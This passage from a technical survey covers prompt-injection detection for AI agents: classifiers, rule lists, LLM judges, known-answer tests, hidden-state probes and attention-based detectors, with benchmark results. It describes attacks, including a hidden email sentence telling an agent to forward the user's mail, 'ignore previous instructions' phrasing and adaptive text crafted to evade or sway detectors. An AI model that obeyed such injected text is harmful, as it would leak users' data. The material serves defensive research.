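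Splitting the text can also make the classifier miss an injection, because if a window ends in the middle of an injected sentence, each half may look harmless. Overlapping windows solve this for passages no longer than the overlap, since each such passage appears whole in at least one window. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping windows in one of its filters. With an overlap of 64 tokens, the inbox result would need six windows instead of five. No practical overlap helps if the parts of an instruction are in two separate emails. Software that cuts off a long text at 512 tokens leaves the rest unscreened.

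The most serious limitation is that the classifier receives the text without the user's request, so it cannot check whether an instruction in an email belongs to the task. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a separate label for any instruction embedded in outside content, harmless or not. Meta dropped the label because it was too broad to be useful, according to the copy of Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* on Hugging Face. The second version labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions.

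That definition leaves out many injections, including the one in the inbox example, which asks for messages to be forwarded but never mentions earlier instructions. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on InjecAgent, a benchmark that places injections in single tool results, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model. Attacks that only stated an instruction succeeded 34.4% of the time without a defence and 33.8% with the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2. When the attack also told the model to ignore its previous instructions, the classifier cut the success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%. Dhouib and colleagues found the same pattern with the open-weight model Nemotron. Prompt Guard 2 lowered the success rate of plain attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%, but lowered the rate for attacks with the extra demand from 33.7% to 0.2%.

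### Training against false alarms

Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on harmless web text, ordinary prompts, public collections of injections and jailbreaks, injections it had generated itself, and examples from attempts to defeat earlier versions. Training begins with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is −log(score) for a malicious example and −log(1 − score) for a benign one. Minimising this loss pushes the scores of known attacks towards 1 and those of known harmless texts towards 0.

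Cross-entropy always rewards more confidence, even on examples that the classifier already labels correctly. A classifier can gain that confidence by learning the quirks of its harmless training examples, and may then treat harmless text without those quirks as suspicious. To discourage this, Meta added a penalty inspired by *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a paper on recognising inputs unlike the training data. The energy of an input x is

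E(x) = −log(e^(z_b) + e^(z_m)),

which becomes strongly negative when either output is large. Meta's model card says only that the penalty applies to large negative energies on benign prompts. In the style of the earlier paper, it could take this form:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · max(0, m − E(x))², with the second term for benign examples only.

Here m is the energy below which the penalty starts, and λ is the penalty's weight. If m is −3, a harmless email with outputs of 2 for benign and −2 for malicious has an energy of about −2 and incurs no penalty. Its score is already a safe 0.02. Outputs of 6 and −6 would reduce the cross-entropy slightly further but lower the energy to −6, for a penalty of 9λ. The classifier therefore gains little from higher confidence on harmless text it already handles well.

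Meta reports that at a false positive rate of 1%, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of English jailbreaks, and the second version of the same size caught 97.5%. The probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. A classifier can therefore rank texts well overall and still miss most attacks at the low false positive rates that a busy agent needs. Meta credits the new loss for the improvement, but it also expanded the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The benchmark is private and covers direct jailbreaks, so the 97.5% does not measure detection of injections in email.

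Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, took a different approach to false alarms in the classifier now called PIGuard. They suspected that existing classifiers relied on trigger words such as "ignore", which appear in many attacks but also in harmless questions. Their method finds those words by testing the classifier itself:

1. They trained a classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. They had generated 435 of the examples to cover neglected formats such as emails, log files and spreadsheets.
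2. They ran the classifier on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged revealed a bias.
3. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens.
4. They added these sentences to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch.

Retraining the classifier from scratch with the additional sentences raised the share of harmless sentences with trigger words that it passed from 64.3% to 87.3%, and its detection rate for attacks from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the biased classifier on the same data raised the first figure only to 68.1%. Li and Liu made the test sentences with the same language model as the additional training sentences, and in much the same way, which probably inflates the result. But the share of ordinary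 harmless texts that the classifier passed also rose, from 81.4% to 85.7%, and those texts came from other people's benchmarks.

### Rules, classifiers and hosted services

The oldest way to screen text is with a list of regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular sequences of characters. A rule might look for "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". Such rules need no training, run almost instantly and make it easy to see why an item was flagged. They can also find things other than suspicious wording, such as invisible characters or links to remote images that could leak data.

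Pattern-matching rules often miss paraphrased attacks. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the rules in an open-source tool called prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly overrode earlier instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections. They caught almost none of the attacks in another public collection.

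Rao and colleagues tested a method that falls between rules and encoders. It counts the words and short phrases in a prompt, gives more weight to rarer ones, and uses a linear classifier to classify the prompt from the weighted counts. The method blocked 96.5% of attacks in held-out data, but also about 13% of harmless prompts. Most of the attacks were jailbreaks, and they came from the same sources as the training examples, so the method might do much worse on injections in tool results.

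Encoder classifiers can use word order and context, which helps them recognise new wordings. The security company Protect AI and Deepset, which makes software for building language-model applications, both adapted the encoder DeBERTa-v3-base. Li and Liu used the same encoder for PIGuard. All the encoders in the table normally process 512 tokens at a time.

| Detector | Encoder | Training data | Languages | Reported results |
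|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-shield rules | None | None; people write the rules | Depends on the rules | Caught 92% of explicit overrides and 35–45% of subtler injections |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | DeBERTa-xsmall | Types of source described | Mainly English | Caught 88.7% of English jailbreaks at 1% false positives |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | mDeBERTa-base | Types of source described | Multilingual; tested in eight languages | Caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks at 1% false positives |
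| Protect AI, version 2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | Closed, according to Li and Liu | English encoder | Caught 48.6% of attacks; flagged 13.8% of harmless texts |
| Deepset | DeBERTa-v3-base | Closed, according to Li and Liu | English encoder | Caught 91.5% of attacks; flagged 65.9% of harmless texts |
| PIGuard | DeBERTa-v3-base | Released in full | English encoder | Caught 77.4% of attacks; flagged 14.3% of harmless texts |

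The two Prompt Guard 2 rows come from Meta's private jailbreak benchmark and the last three rows from a test by Li and Liu, so the figures are comparable only within each group. In Li and Liu's test, Deepset's classifier caught the most attacks of the three but flagged two-thirds of harmless texts. These false alarms may explain why it did badly when Meta compared detectors on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated everyday tasks. Meta measured the share of attacks each detector prevented when it was allowed to reduce utility by 3%. Deepset's prevented 13.5% and Protect AI's 22.2%, compared with 78.4% and 81.2% for the small and large versions of Prompt Guard 2. A detector with many false alarms can stay within that limit only if the developer raises its threshold so far that it also misses most attacks.

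Outside tests of Prompt Guard 2 are less favourable. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the larger version reduced the success rates of the two strongest fixed attacks from about 42% each to 26% and 36%. It also reduced utility on clean tasks from 81.4% to 71.1%. Dhouib and colleagues used the same threshold with Google's Gemma and found no loss of utility on clean tasks. The utility results may differ because the agents fetched different data or the teams handled flagged results differently. Any one of these figures could be a poor guide to the classifier's effect on another agent.

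Published latencies are also hard to compare. Meta reports 19.3 milliseconds per 512-token window for the small version of Prompt Guard 2 and 92.4 for the large one, on a data-centre GPU. It also reports 92.4 milliseconds for the first Prompt Guard, but Li and Liu measured 15.3 milliseconds per input for that model under their own conditions. They measured between 15 and 16 milliseconds for PIGuard and the Deepset and Protect AI classifiers. All of these delays are short for an agent that may take several seconds to generate its next step.

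Hosted services such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor run the classifier on the vendor's servers. Prompt Shields accepts the user's message and outside documents as separate inputs and classifies each one, while Model Armor lets the developer set the confidence level required to flag a text. The developer doesn't have to run or update a model, but must send possibly private text to the service and accept changes in its behaviour when the vendor updates it. Li and Liu didn't test either service, but they did test Lakera Guard, another hosted product. It caught 53.2% of attacks, flagged 9.1% of harmless texts and took 710 milliseconds per input, probably including some time to send data over the network.

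Outsiders often lack the information to explain such differences. Li and Liu describe the training data and methods as closed for Deepset's classifier, Protect AI's classifier and Meta's first classifier, although Deepset has published a collection of injections. Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 describes the kinds of training data but does not list the datasets or their sizes, so nobody outside Meta can rule out overlap between the training data and a public benchmark. Such overlap would make the classifier look better than it is.

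### What to do with a flagged result

A classifier's score has no effect until the agent's software acts on it. The software can respond in four main ways, which lead to very different outcomes for the user whose twelfth email is malicious.

| Action | What the agent's model receives | Outcome in the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Block the task | Nothing further | No mail leaves, but the user gets an error instead of a summary |
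| Replace the result with a notice | A statement that the software removed the data | No mail leaves, but the agent cannot summarise any of the twelve messages |
| Cut out the suspect passage | All twelve messages without the hidden sentence | The user gets a full summary, if the cut is accurate |
| Add a warning | All twelve messages and a note that they may contain an injection | The user gets a full summary, if the model heeds the warning |

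Blocking is the safest response when the classifier correctly detects an injection, but it lets an outsider disable the assistant. Anyone who knows the user's email address could send one obvious injection each morning and stop the assistant from summarising the inbox.

Replacing the result lets the agent continue, perhaps with data from another tool. The implementation in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, screens every tool result with Prompt Guard 2 and replaces the whole result with a short notice if it is flagged. When Dhouib and colleagues used this implementation with Gemma, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 53.4% to 37.9% and task completion under attack from 55.5%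 to 34.1%. Task completion without attacks hardly changed, so most of the loss must have come from results that contained both an injection and data the agent needed. Screening each email separately would reduce the damage in the inbox example, because the notice would replace only the twelfth message.

A warning preserves all the data and does little harm after a false alarm. But like delimiters, it leaves the attack in the context window and relies on the model to resist it, so it is better suited to uncertain cases than to clear ones. Cloudflare's hosted detector gives lower scores to more suspicious prompts. A score of 1 to 19 indicates a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate one, and 50 to 99 a low one. A developer could remove text that scores in the first band and add a warning to text in the second.

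### DataFilter

Removing the injection is the most attractive option, but an ordinary classifier cannot do it precisely because it scores a window of text without identifying the injected words. DataFilter, built by Wang and colleagues, generates a cleaned copy of the data instead of a score. It is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. It also receives the user's instruction, which helps it decide which instructions in the data belong to the task.

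Wang and colleagues started with about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, each with some accompanying data. They kept a clean copy of every example and made three more with simulated injections. One type of injection simply added an instruction from another example, another told the model to ignore what came before, and the last pretended that the original task was already finished. The injection was at the start of the data in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point between in the rest. Training then minimised

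loss = −log p(clean data | user's instruction, data with or without an injection).

Training on the clean copies teaches the filter to leave harmless data alone. After deleting an injection, early versions sometimes invented a continuation for the remaining text. Wang and colleagues therefore shortened the harmless data in some of the injected examples to train the filter to stop even where a text ended abruptly. Tools often return data in JSON, a format of named fields that a single missing bracket can make unreadable, so the software filters each field name and value separately and then rebuilds the structure.

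Their tests with GPT-4o show a clear advantage over Prompt Guard 2. The AgentDojo attack in the table presents the injection as an important instruction to carry out first.

| Measure | No defence | Prompt Guard 2 | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: clean tasks completed | 81.4% | 71.1% | 79.4% |
| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 42.2% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed under attack | 46.7% | 35.7% | 72.5% |
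| InjecAgent: success rate of plain instructions | 34.4% | 33.8% | 2.0% |

DataFilter also worked on a type of injection it wasn't trained on, in which the injected text refers to the user's task to seem relevant. With a small Llama model as the target, it lowered that attack's success rate from 82.2% to 2.6%.

DataFilter differs from Prompt Guard 2 in its size, its input and what it does to an injection, so the table cannot show which difference matters most. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a filter without the user's instruction. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but it did so by deleting everything that resembled an instruction, including harmless material, and utility fell. Such a filter would remove almost all of an email listing the week's tasks, for example. The user's instruction therefore seems to matter mainly for keeping the agent useful.

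From typical prices and speeds, Wang and colleagues estimated that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an AgentDojo task, which is 4% more time with GPT-5.1 and 17.5% more with the faster GPT-4o. The filter works poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers may have to extract a short version of the request for it. If it wrongly deletes a sentence from a genuine email, the agent's summary omits that point and the user gets no notice that something is missing. The near-zero attack success rates come from tests with fixed attacks. An automated attacker that kept revising its text against the filter succeeded in 83% of cases.

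## Detectors that use a second language model or the model's internal activations

DataFilter works well because it is a language model that can relate a sentence to the user's request, but it requires training. A general-purpose model already has much of that ability, so a developer can ask one whether a tool result contains an injection. Known-answer detection also uses a second model, but checks whether the suspect text keeps it from completing a simple task. Other detectors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, instead of its answer.

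### A language model as judge

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, relied on prompting alone. (Their method shares its name with the security company behind FrontierBreach.) In the inbox example, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software holds back the mail server's reply before adding it to the context window.
2. The software sends the reply to a second model, the guard model, and asks whether it contains an injection.
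3. If the answer is no, the software passes the reply on unchanged.
4. If the answer is yes, the guard model copies out the injected words.
5. The software finds those words in the reply and deletes the passage. The search allows for other characters between the words, because models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy text.
6. The agent's model receives all twelve emails without the hidden sentence.

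Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. They used four standard attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of the attacks succeeded. The false negative rate in the table is the share of injected tool results that the detector missed.

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
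|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| Protect AI's encoder classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |

When GPT-4.1 runs the agent, more than half of the attacks succeed, but as a guard it misses only about one injected tool result in 770. This is because an agent's model has to choose its next action from everything in its context window, so it may follow an injected order to forward mail instead of the user's request. The guard model has no tools and only has to answer a question about the text. The order doesn't tell it how to answer, and the order's presence is evidence for a "yes". The attacker also wrote the order to redirect an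 agent, not to influence a guard.

That last advantage disappears once attackers know about the guard. The guard model has no separate channel for instructions either, so text aimed at it can sway its verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys studies in which adding short phrases to a text raised the score a judge model gave it, regardless of the text's quality. Shi and colleagues ran an automated attacker that revised its text against PromptArmor, and it achieved only 0.34% of its goals. But the attacks it produced were also fairly weak. Against an agent with no defence, they achieved 37% of their goals, compared with 70% for attacks developed without the guard.

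A guard model can also be too weak to tell injected tool results from harmless ones. GPT-3.5 could not explain the term "prompt injection", and it missed 60.2% of injected results. Adding a definition to its prompt cut the misses to 15.7% but raised false positives from 0.06% to 11.2%. The open-weight Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 62.6% of harmless results. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 75.7% of the injected ones instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind, with or without reasoning.

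Judges had performed badly in earlier experiments with weaker models and simpler prompts. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B a plain yes-or-no question about whether a text contained injected instructions, and it flagged between 89% and 100% of harmless texts, depending on the task. PromptArmor's success doesn't seem to come from GPT-4.1 having memorised AgentDojo. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of the benchmark's texts, its continuations closely matched the originals in only 3.5% of cases.

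However, these low error rates may not carry over to other data. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptArmor on question-answering and text-processing tasks, where it missed an average of 45.9% of injected texts, although it flagged only 1.3% of harmless ones. Some of these injections ask for a different answer to the user's own question, which looks less suspicious than an order to transfer money. A judge that knows the user's task is more likely to notice a mismatch, but it still has to infer what the user would want.

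### Judges under a time limit

If a judge takes 1.5 seconds to check each tool result and the agent fetches 30 results one after another, the checks add 45 seconds to the task. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) studies this problem at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which runs such a judge for public-service chatbots.

Their prompt makes the judge fill in a fixed form. The judge first sets aside any fictional or academic framing, then assigns the request to a category and estimates its potential harm. It then challenges its draft verdict, for example by considering whether a blunt request might be an ordinary office instruction. Finally, it gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the software converts to a score from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently an attack). For every model tested, this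 form produced better results than the simpler prompt in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks for a verdict directly.

The test set contained 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's chatbots and 159 attacks that an automated system had generated. Le and colleagues ranked detectors by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, with recall (R), another name for the true positive rate:

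F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Time per prompt | Attacks caught (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.04 s | 25 | 37 | 0.23 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.04 s | 63 | 133 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a model specialised for safety | 0.53 s | 117 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 s | 138 | 30 | 0.84 |
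| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | 2.02 s | 146 | 37 | 0.85 |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 4.04 s | 125 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 s | 142 | 28 | 0.86 |

GovTech deployed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because it was nearly as accurate as the slower judges. GPT-5.1 had the highest F1 because it raised very few false alarms, though it caught fewer attacks than the other judges. Letting the models reason privately before filling in the form took more computation and lowered F1 in every case.

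These results provide little evidence about how well the judges detect injections in tool results, because the attacks were messages typed to a chatbot and many of them were jailbreaks. The judges all date from 2025, so newer models may be faster or more accurate.

Le and colleagues also combined judges using a weighted average of their scores. The best pair, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, reached an F1 of 0.896, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone. Adding more judges often made the result worse, and every group of four did worse than the best three judges within it. Adding the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.1 helped very slightly, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash hurt. With only 159 attacks, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

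*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) gave one model three roles. One copy argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third receives both arguments and gives the verdict. The paper compared this with a single judge on 5,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant, and on 330 of Li and Liu's harmless texts with trigger words.

| Model | Email attacks caught: single judge | Email attacks caught: CourtGuard | Harmless texts passed: single judge | Harmless texts passed: CourtGuard |
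|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

With two of the three models, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than the single judge but missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski suspect that the single judge often reaches a verdict before writing its analysis, whereas CourtGuard's judge has to weigh two arguments, which a small model may write poorly. A developer might get a similar reduction in false alarms by raising the threshold of a judge that reports its confidence, without paying for two extra calls.

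### Known-answer detection

Unlike a judge, which must not follow the injected instructions if it is to work, known-answer detection works only if the detector's model follows them. The investor and programmer Yohei Nakajima proposed this method in 2022.

1. The software generates a random secret, such as a string of seven letters.
2. It instructs a second model to repeat the secret and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text.
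3. If the model's output contains the secret, the software treats the text as clean. If the secret is missing, the software flags the text.

The model should repeat the secret when given an ordinary email. When given the twelfth email in the inbox, it may start writing about forwarded messages instead, which reveals that the email contains something a model will obey. If g is the detector's model, s the instruction to repeat secret k, x the text being checked, and ‖ joins two texts, the software flags x when k does not appear in g(s ‖ x). The test does not use the user's task.

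With an ordinary model, the test makes too many errors. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it flagged up to 10% of harmless texts and missed up to 21% of injections that an optimisation program had written. A model that resists injections well is a poor choice here, because it will repeat the secret whatever the email contains. DataSentinel therefore trains the detector's model to be easier to hijack, while an imaginary attacker tries to hijack the agent without disturbing the detector. The training objective is

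min over g { average of max over x′ [ −ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(t ‖ x′)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) }.

Here x is a clean text and x′ is a text with an injection. The agent's model is f, the user's instruction is t, and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the target output. The first average is over pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and the second is over clean texts. The weights α and β balance the terms, and both were 1 in the main experiments.

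The inner maximum represents the attacker, who chooses x′ to make both losses in the square brackets small, so that the detector still repeats the secret and the agent's model still does what the attacker wants. The outer minimum represents the defender, who adjusts g so that the detector repeats the secret on clean text (a small loss) but fails to repeat it on injected text (a large loss). Suppose the detector gives the secret a probability of 90% after a clean email and 80% after an injected one. Training pushes the first probability towards 100% and the second towards zero, while the attacker tries to push the second back up.

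Liu and colleagues approximated this by alternating between the two sides for three rounds. In each round they optimised a string of text that connects clean data to an injected task, then updated the detector on the resulting examples. They used 500 short news texts and Mistral-7B, and training took about three hours on one GPU rented for $0.90. On seven kinds of language task, such as summarising and spam detection, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless texts and missed at most 7% of injections. It did much worse under adaptive attack when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's.

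Other teams found larger weaknesses in DataSentinel. In Shi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, it flagged only 0.1% of harmless tool results but missed 48.8% of injected ones, and the attack success rate was 38.6%. Zou and colleagues found that it flagged every harmless text in two collections of long documents. The detector had trained on short news items, so both structured tool results and long documents were unfamiliar. A more basic problem is that harmless instructions can also distract the detector, and its test cannot distinguish them from attacks. An email telling the user to enter a verification code may therefore trigger an alarm even when the agent needs that code.

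### Linear probes on hidden states

The list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Unlike the encoders described earlier, an agent's model computes it only from the text up to that token, so the last token's hidden state is the only one that can reflect the whole input. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes this hidden state as its input. If h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, the probe computes

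score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here, w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by a learned weight, and b is a constant. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Training adjusts only w and b, using the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary classifier, and leaves the language model unchanged.

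PIShield is a linear probe that Zou and colleagues trained on 20,000 texts from Alpaca and Wikipedia, ranging from short passages to articles of 10,000 words. They inserted an instruction into half of the texts and left the rest clean. They ran every text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a separate probe on each layer's activations and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. The last layer was not the best, perhaps because its activations mainly serve to predict the next token.

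On average, PIShield flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones. It took 0.033 seconds per text, compared with 1.04 seconds for PromptArmor and 0.75 seconds for DataSentinel. When Zou and colleagues tried the version of Llama from before instruction training, the probe did not work well at any layer. This suggests that the probe uses a distinction the model learned during that training.

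The probe takes little compute because it uses only the numbers from the model's first pass, which processes the input. It adds a few thousand multiplications to a computation that already takes billions for each token. A judge also has to generate a verdict, often with several sentences of analysis, and each token it generates takes another pass through the model. As tested, PIShield still requires its own pass, because it processes the suspect text without the user's task or the rest of the agent's context.

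PIShield does not use the task, so it detects instructions in general and, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, may flag data that legitimately contains them. Their harmless test texts were mostly passages and documents for answering questions, so an inbox full of requests from colleagues would be a harder test. An earlier detector, TaskTracker, does use the task, by comparing the model's hidden states before and after it reads outside data. In the same tests, TaskTracker flagged 27% of harmless texts and missed 32% of injected ones.

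A developer can read a model's hidden states only if its weights are available or its provider exposes those states. Most commercial services return only text. Zou and colleagues suggest using a small open-weight model as a stand-in, which gives the developer hidden states to read but adds another model to run. Companies that build closed models can probe them directly. Anthropic calls some of its prompt injection detectors "probes", but the name alone does not show that they read hidden states.

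### Attention Tracker

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) used a different internal signal, the model's attention weights. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head assigns tokens weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current token's hidden state. Hung and colleagues found that when certain heads process the last token of a clean input, they assign much of the weight to the user's instruction. When the data contains an injection, much of that weight moves to the injected text. They call this shift the distraction effect.

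To find the relevant heads, they generated 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injection. They measured the weight that each head gave to the instruction and kept the head if

(μ_clean − 4σ_clean) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0,

where μ is the mean weight and σ its standard deviation. A head passes only if its weights on clean and injected text are far apart compared with their usual variation. In Llama 3, about 0.3% of heads passed. At run time, the detector averages the weight that these heads give to the instruction and flags the input if this focus score falls below a threshold. If three heads give the instruction 60%, 50% and 40% of their weight on a clean email, the score is 0.5. If an injection reduces the weights to 20%, 15% and 10%, the score falls to 0.15.

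Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two public datasets with five small open-weight models. The researchers reported that the same attention heads worked across datasets.

Attention Tracker's earlier results did not hold for agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on the same five models with banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo. The average AUROC was 0.57, and choosing the attention heads from AgentDojo examples raised it only to 0.62. This is partly because Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls during an attack, which excludes the 41.7% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B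 whose focus rose on AgentDojo.

Kawasaki and Lee replaced the simple average with a linear classifier that uses every attention head and can give each one a positive or negative weight. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when it was trained on AgentDojo examples, but between 0.62 and 0.65 when it was trained on any of three other datasets. The exact figures are uncertain because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples, but a developer who wants to use attention signals in an agent needs training examples from that kind of agent.

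They also trained ordinary hidden-state probes, which worked well on the dataset they were trained on but averaged an AUROC of only 0.58 on the others. This casts some doubt on how well PIShield would transfer to tool results, but it isn't a direct test, because the probes used the last layer, which Zou and colleagues had found to be a poor choice, and often had far less training data.

Reading attention weights takes more memory than reading hidden states. The method needs only the last token's weights, but the software used in the experiment stored a full table for every head. With an input of 2,048 tokens, this raised memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a hidden-state probe used 2.2 gigabytes. Better software could reduce the difference.

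### PVDetector

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (July 2026), in *PVDetector*, looked for a signal that a request breaks the agent's own rules. Their main test case is a recipe assistant whose system prompt tells it to refuse unrelated questions. The method first needs a small set of ordinary requests, with no attacks among them:

1. The researchers collect 30 pairs of requests. One request in each pair is on topic, such as how to bake a cake, and the other is off topic, such as why people should recycle.
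2. They run each request through the agent's model and record the last token's hidden state at every layer.
3. At each layer, they subtract the on-topic hidden state from the off-topic one and average the differences over all the pairs. The result, v, is a direction that represents breaking the rules.
4. For a new input with hidden state h, the software computes the score (h·v) / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A higher score means that h lies further in that direction.
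5. The software combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of request and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

The arithmetic is much like a linear probe's, but the weights come from subtraction instead of optimisation. Wang and colleagues call the method training-free, though it needs the example pairs, and 100 harmless requests to set the threshold.

With three open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks and flagged between 0.3% and 2.7% of harmless requests. Prompt Guard 2 missed more than 98% of attacks that falsely present the original task as already finished. Attacks lowered the rule-breaking score, but it stayed well above the score of harmless requests even when the model answered. The model's hidden states therefore still contained information about the rule that its answer broke.

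The attackers in these tests were users who typed their requests directly, so the results don't show whether PVDetector would catch an injection in an email. The direction it measures separates permitted topics from forbidden ones, so it may miss an injected request to forward mail, which an email assistant's rules permit. The direction also depends on the agent. One taken from the recipe assistant missed 24.7% of one type of attack on a travel planner that used the same Llama model, although this approach worked much better with Qwen.

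### How the methods compare

The times in the table come from Zou and colleagues, except those for PVDetector and the GovTech judges. Wang and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds for Attention Tracker, about 40 times the figure from Zou and colleagues, so the time depends on the implementation.

| Method | Computation for each check | Time | Access needed | Use of the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
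| Judge | A second model generates a verdict | 1.0 s for PromptArmor; 1.4–5.9 s for GovTech's judges | Any model's public service | Optional; the developer can include it |
| DataSentinel | A second model tries to repeat a secret | 0.75 s | Weights of the second model | None |
| PIShield | One pass through a model, with no generation | 0.03 s | Hidden states of the agent's model or a stand-in | None |
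| Attention Tracker | Can use the agent's own pass | 0.04 s | Attention weights | Measures attention to the instruction |
| PVDetector | Can use the agent's own pass | 0.11 s | Hidden states of the agent's model | Checks the request against the agent's rules |

Judges are the easiest detectors to adopt with a closed commercial model and the best suited to explaining why they flagged something. They are also the slowest, and the only ones an attacker can try to persuade. DataSentinel keeps its expected answer secret so that an attacker can't include it in the injected text, but the attacker can still look for text that redirects the agent without disrupting the detector.

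A probe has no instructions for an attacker to override, but the attacker's text still determines the hidden states it reads. Someone with the model's weights can therefore search for an injection that the probe scores as harmless. When their developers tested them against such searches, PIShield missed at most 2% of attacks and PVDetector missed none. Zou and colleagues suggest that controlling the model conflicts with evading the probe, because text that makes a model follow an instruction also tends to make the instruction detectable in its hidden states. This argument is strongest when the probe reads the agent's own model. If the probe reads a separate, smaller model, the attacker can look for text that affects the agent's model but is hard to detect in the smaller model's hidden states.

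## Classifiers that check the agent's actions and answers before they take effect

The detectors described so far check text for signs of an attack before it reaches the agent. An output classifier checks whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, so the wording of the attack matters less. An attacker can phrase the hidden sentence in the inbox example in many ways, but the theft succeeds only if the agent calls the tool that sends mail and gives it the attacker's address.

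A check at this stage can also ignore attacks that the agent has resisted. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how stopping earlier affects task completion, using AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 16% of the time and the agent completed 69% of the user's tasks. Two detectors that ended the task whenever they found an injection in a tool result cut completion to about 21%, because the agent would have completed many of the tasks they ended.

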